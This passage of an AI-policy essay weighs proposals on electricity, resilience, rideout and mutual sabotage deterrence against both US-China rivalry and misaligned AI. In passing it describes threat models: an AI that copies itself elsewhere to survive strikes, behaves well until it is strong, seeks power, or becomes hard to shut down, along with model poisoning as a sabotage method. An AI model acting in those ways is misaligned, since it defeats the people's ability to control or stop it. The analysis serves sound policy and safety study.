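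**More electricity.** Fist and colleagues want Congress to speed up permits, grid connections and transmission lines, because China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year. They cite a projection that a single training run might need 4–14 gigawatts by 2030. More electricity clearly helps in a rivalry, but it would also speed up the most dangerous AI development, so it is hard to see how the measure meets the first criterion.

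Their defence is that a longer lead gives more time to manage the risks. They estimate the American lead at about eight months and think their measures against China could together extend it beyond two years, though they call even that lead fragile because a spy could steal the weights. The extra time is useful only if companies spend it on safety. New transmission projects take about ten years on average, so new lines would make little difference if companies automated AI research by 2028, as some of their leaders expect. Customers who accept power cuts when the grid is congested could connect much sooner, and the same equipment could cut their power in an AI emergency. This part of the proposal is therefore better suited than the rest to both rivalry with China and misaligned AI.

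### Resilience as an advantage

Fist and colleagues' proposals for resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, include using AI to find and patch flaws in widely used software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think AI helps attackers more than defenders in biology, because attackers mostly lack information while defenders mostly need factories and equipment. Screening would help against a hostile state, a terrorist or a rogue AI system that ordered DNA from a commercial supplier. It is one of the few measures that also covers the small groups James Fearon worries about most.

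Jackson gives a competitive reason for resilience. He distinguishes five AI races: technology, economic adoption, global markets, military use and avoiding disaster. He thinks the first country to cross a technological finish line will gain the benefits over time rather than all at once.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country earns 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 30 to accidents, for a net gain of 70. A second country starts two years later and earns the same but loses only 10, for a net gain of 90. Its total gain overtakes the first country's nine years after the first country started. If the first country's accidents also cost the second 20 a year, the second gains only 70 a year and never catches up. Jackson therefore wants countries to protect themselves against other people's AI as well as their own.

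His scenarios are hypothetical and fall between abundance and cataclysm. His argument best fits the wide range of futures in which AI does serious but recoverable damage. It fits less well if the first country to build superintelligence could permanently dominate the rest, since there would be no long race for a resilient country to win. It also fits less well if nobody could control the superintelligence, because then no country would win.

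*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies the same concern with survival to national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is a serious danger to the United States. They want the country to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that neither side would gain much by attacking. Their model is the Cold War, when less vulnerable nuclear forces reduced the pressure to strike first. They would neither try to win the AGI race nor restrict the pace of progress.

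Rideout should work well in a rivalry if a lead in AGI is less decisive than many people fear. It helps less against misaligned AI because it does not slow AI development, so safety researchers get no extra time. Kreps and colleagues also discuss the danger of a long ambiguous period before AGI, which Rideout would not shorten.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system, strengthening sites and adding backups. These measures would make it harder for China to destroy the data centres, but they could also make it harder for Americans to shut down a misaligned AI running inside them. They help against both threats only if officials keep a complete list of the sites and a tested way to switch each one off. Hardening power grids, hospitals and water systems doesn't create this problem, so it makes sense to do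 that first.

Better defences may also encourage people to take more risk. Fist and colleagues say that resilience could raise the level of AI capability at which pacing becomes necessary. That is reasonable if the defences work against the stronger systems, but officials might allow companies to go further before discovering that the defences fail.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes a more confrontational approach. It argues that a state would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, states would therefore stop one another by cyberattack, or even by bombing data centres and power supplies. Fear of sabotage would deter anyone from trying to dominate. The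 paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

Deterrence has some appeal if misalignment is the danger. A careless project would risk attack no matter who ran it, and no government would need to trust another's promises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could delay very advanced AI, leaving more time for safety research.

But the threat works only if rivals can see a dangerous project and stop it in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies this as a key assumption. Mazarr doubts that it holds, since AI improves through many small steps and no obvious threshold would justify starting a war. He adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.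 They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should try to make the threats more stable.

Misalignment makes three of these difficulties worse.

- **Timing.** Bombing a data centre achieves little once a system has copied itself elsewhere. A system that behaved well until it was strong would give rivals no reason to strike earlier.
- **Secrecy.** Developers who fear sabotage have a reason to hide their work, which would shut out the outsiders best placed to notice misbehaviour.
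- **Design.** *Against racing to AGI* warns that states under such a regime would want AI that strongly favours its owner and polices rivals, and that this might encourage power-seeking in the systems themselves.

The sabotage could also cause an accident. Barnett and Scher list model poisoning, or corrupting what a model learns, as one possible method. Poisoning meant to weaken a model may instead make it behave unpredictably.

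Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each improves its intelligence, keeps investing in AI and makes its society more resilient. He points out that the nuclear peace rested on each side's inability to disarm the other, not on standing threats to strike first. His plan is less dangerous than mutual sabotage if AI advances gradually, as he expects. But if automated research produced a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a promise not to interfere would not protect either country from a rival that had lost control of its AI.

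### A common interest

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity can realise the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful control over their own lives alongside AI and competing states have enough stability to make that possible. This connects the two futures, because a war would wreck any effort to manage AI safely, and machines beyond human control would make the balance between states irrelevant.

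*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) introduced the paper to Chinese readers for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. It highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". They plainly share this interest when the threat is a system that nobody controls, but less clearly when each government thinks the other's victory would end its independence, because the same fear then gives each a reason to race. Talks about accidents and loss of control are therefore more likely to produce an agreement both sides will keep than talks about who should lead.
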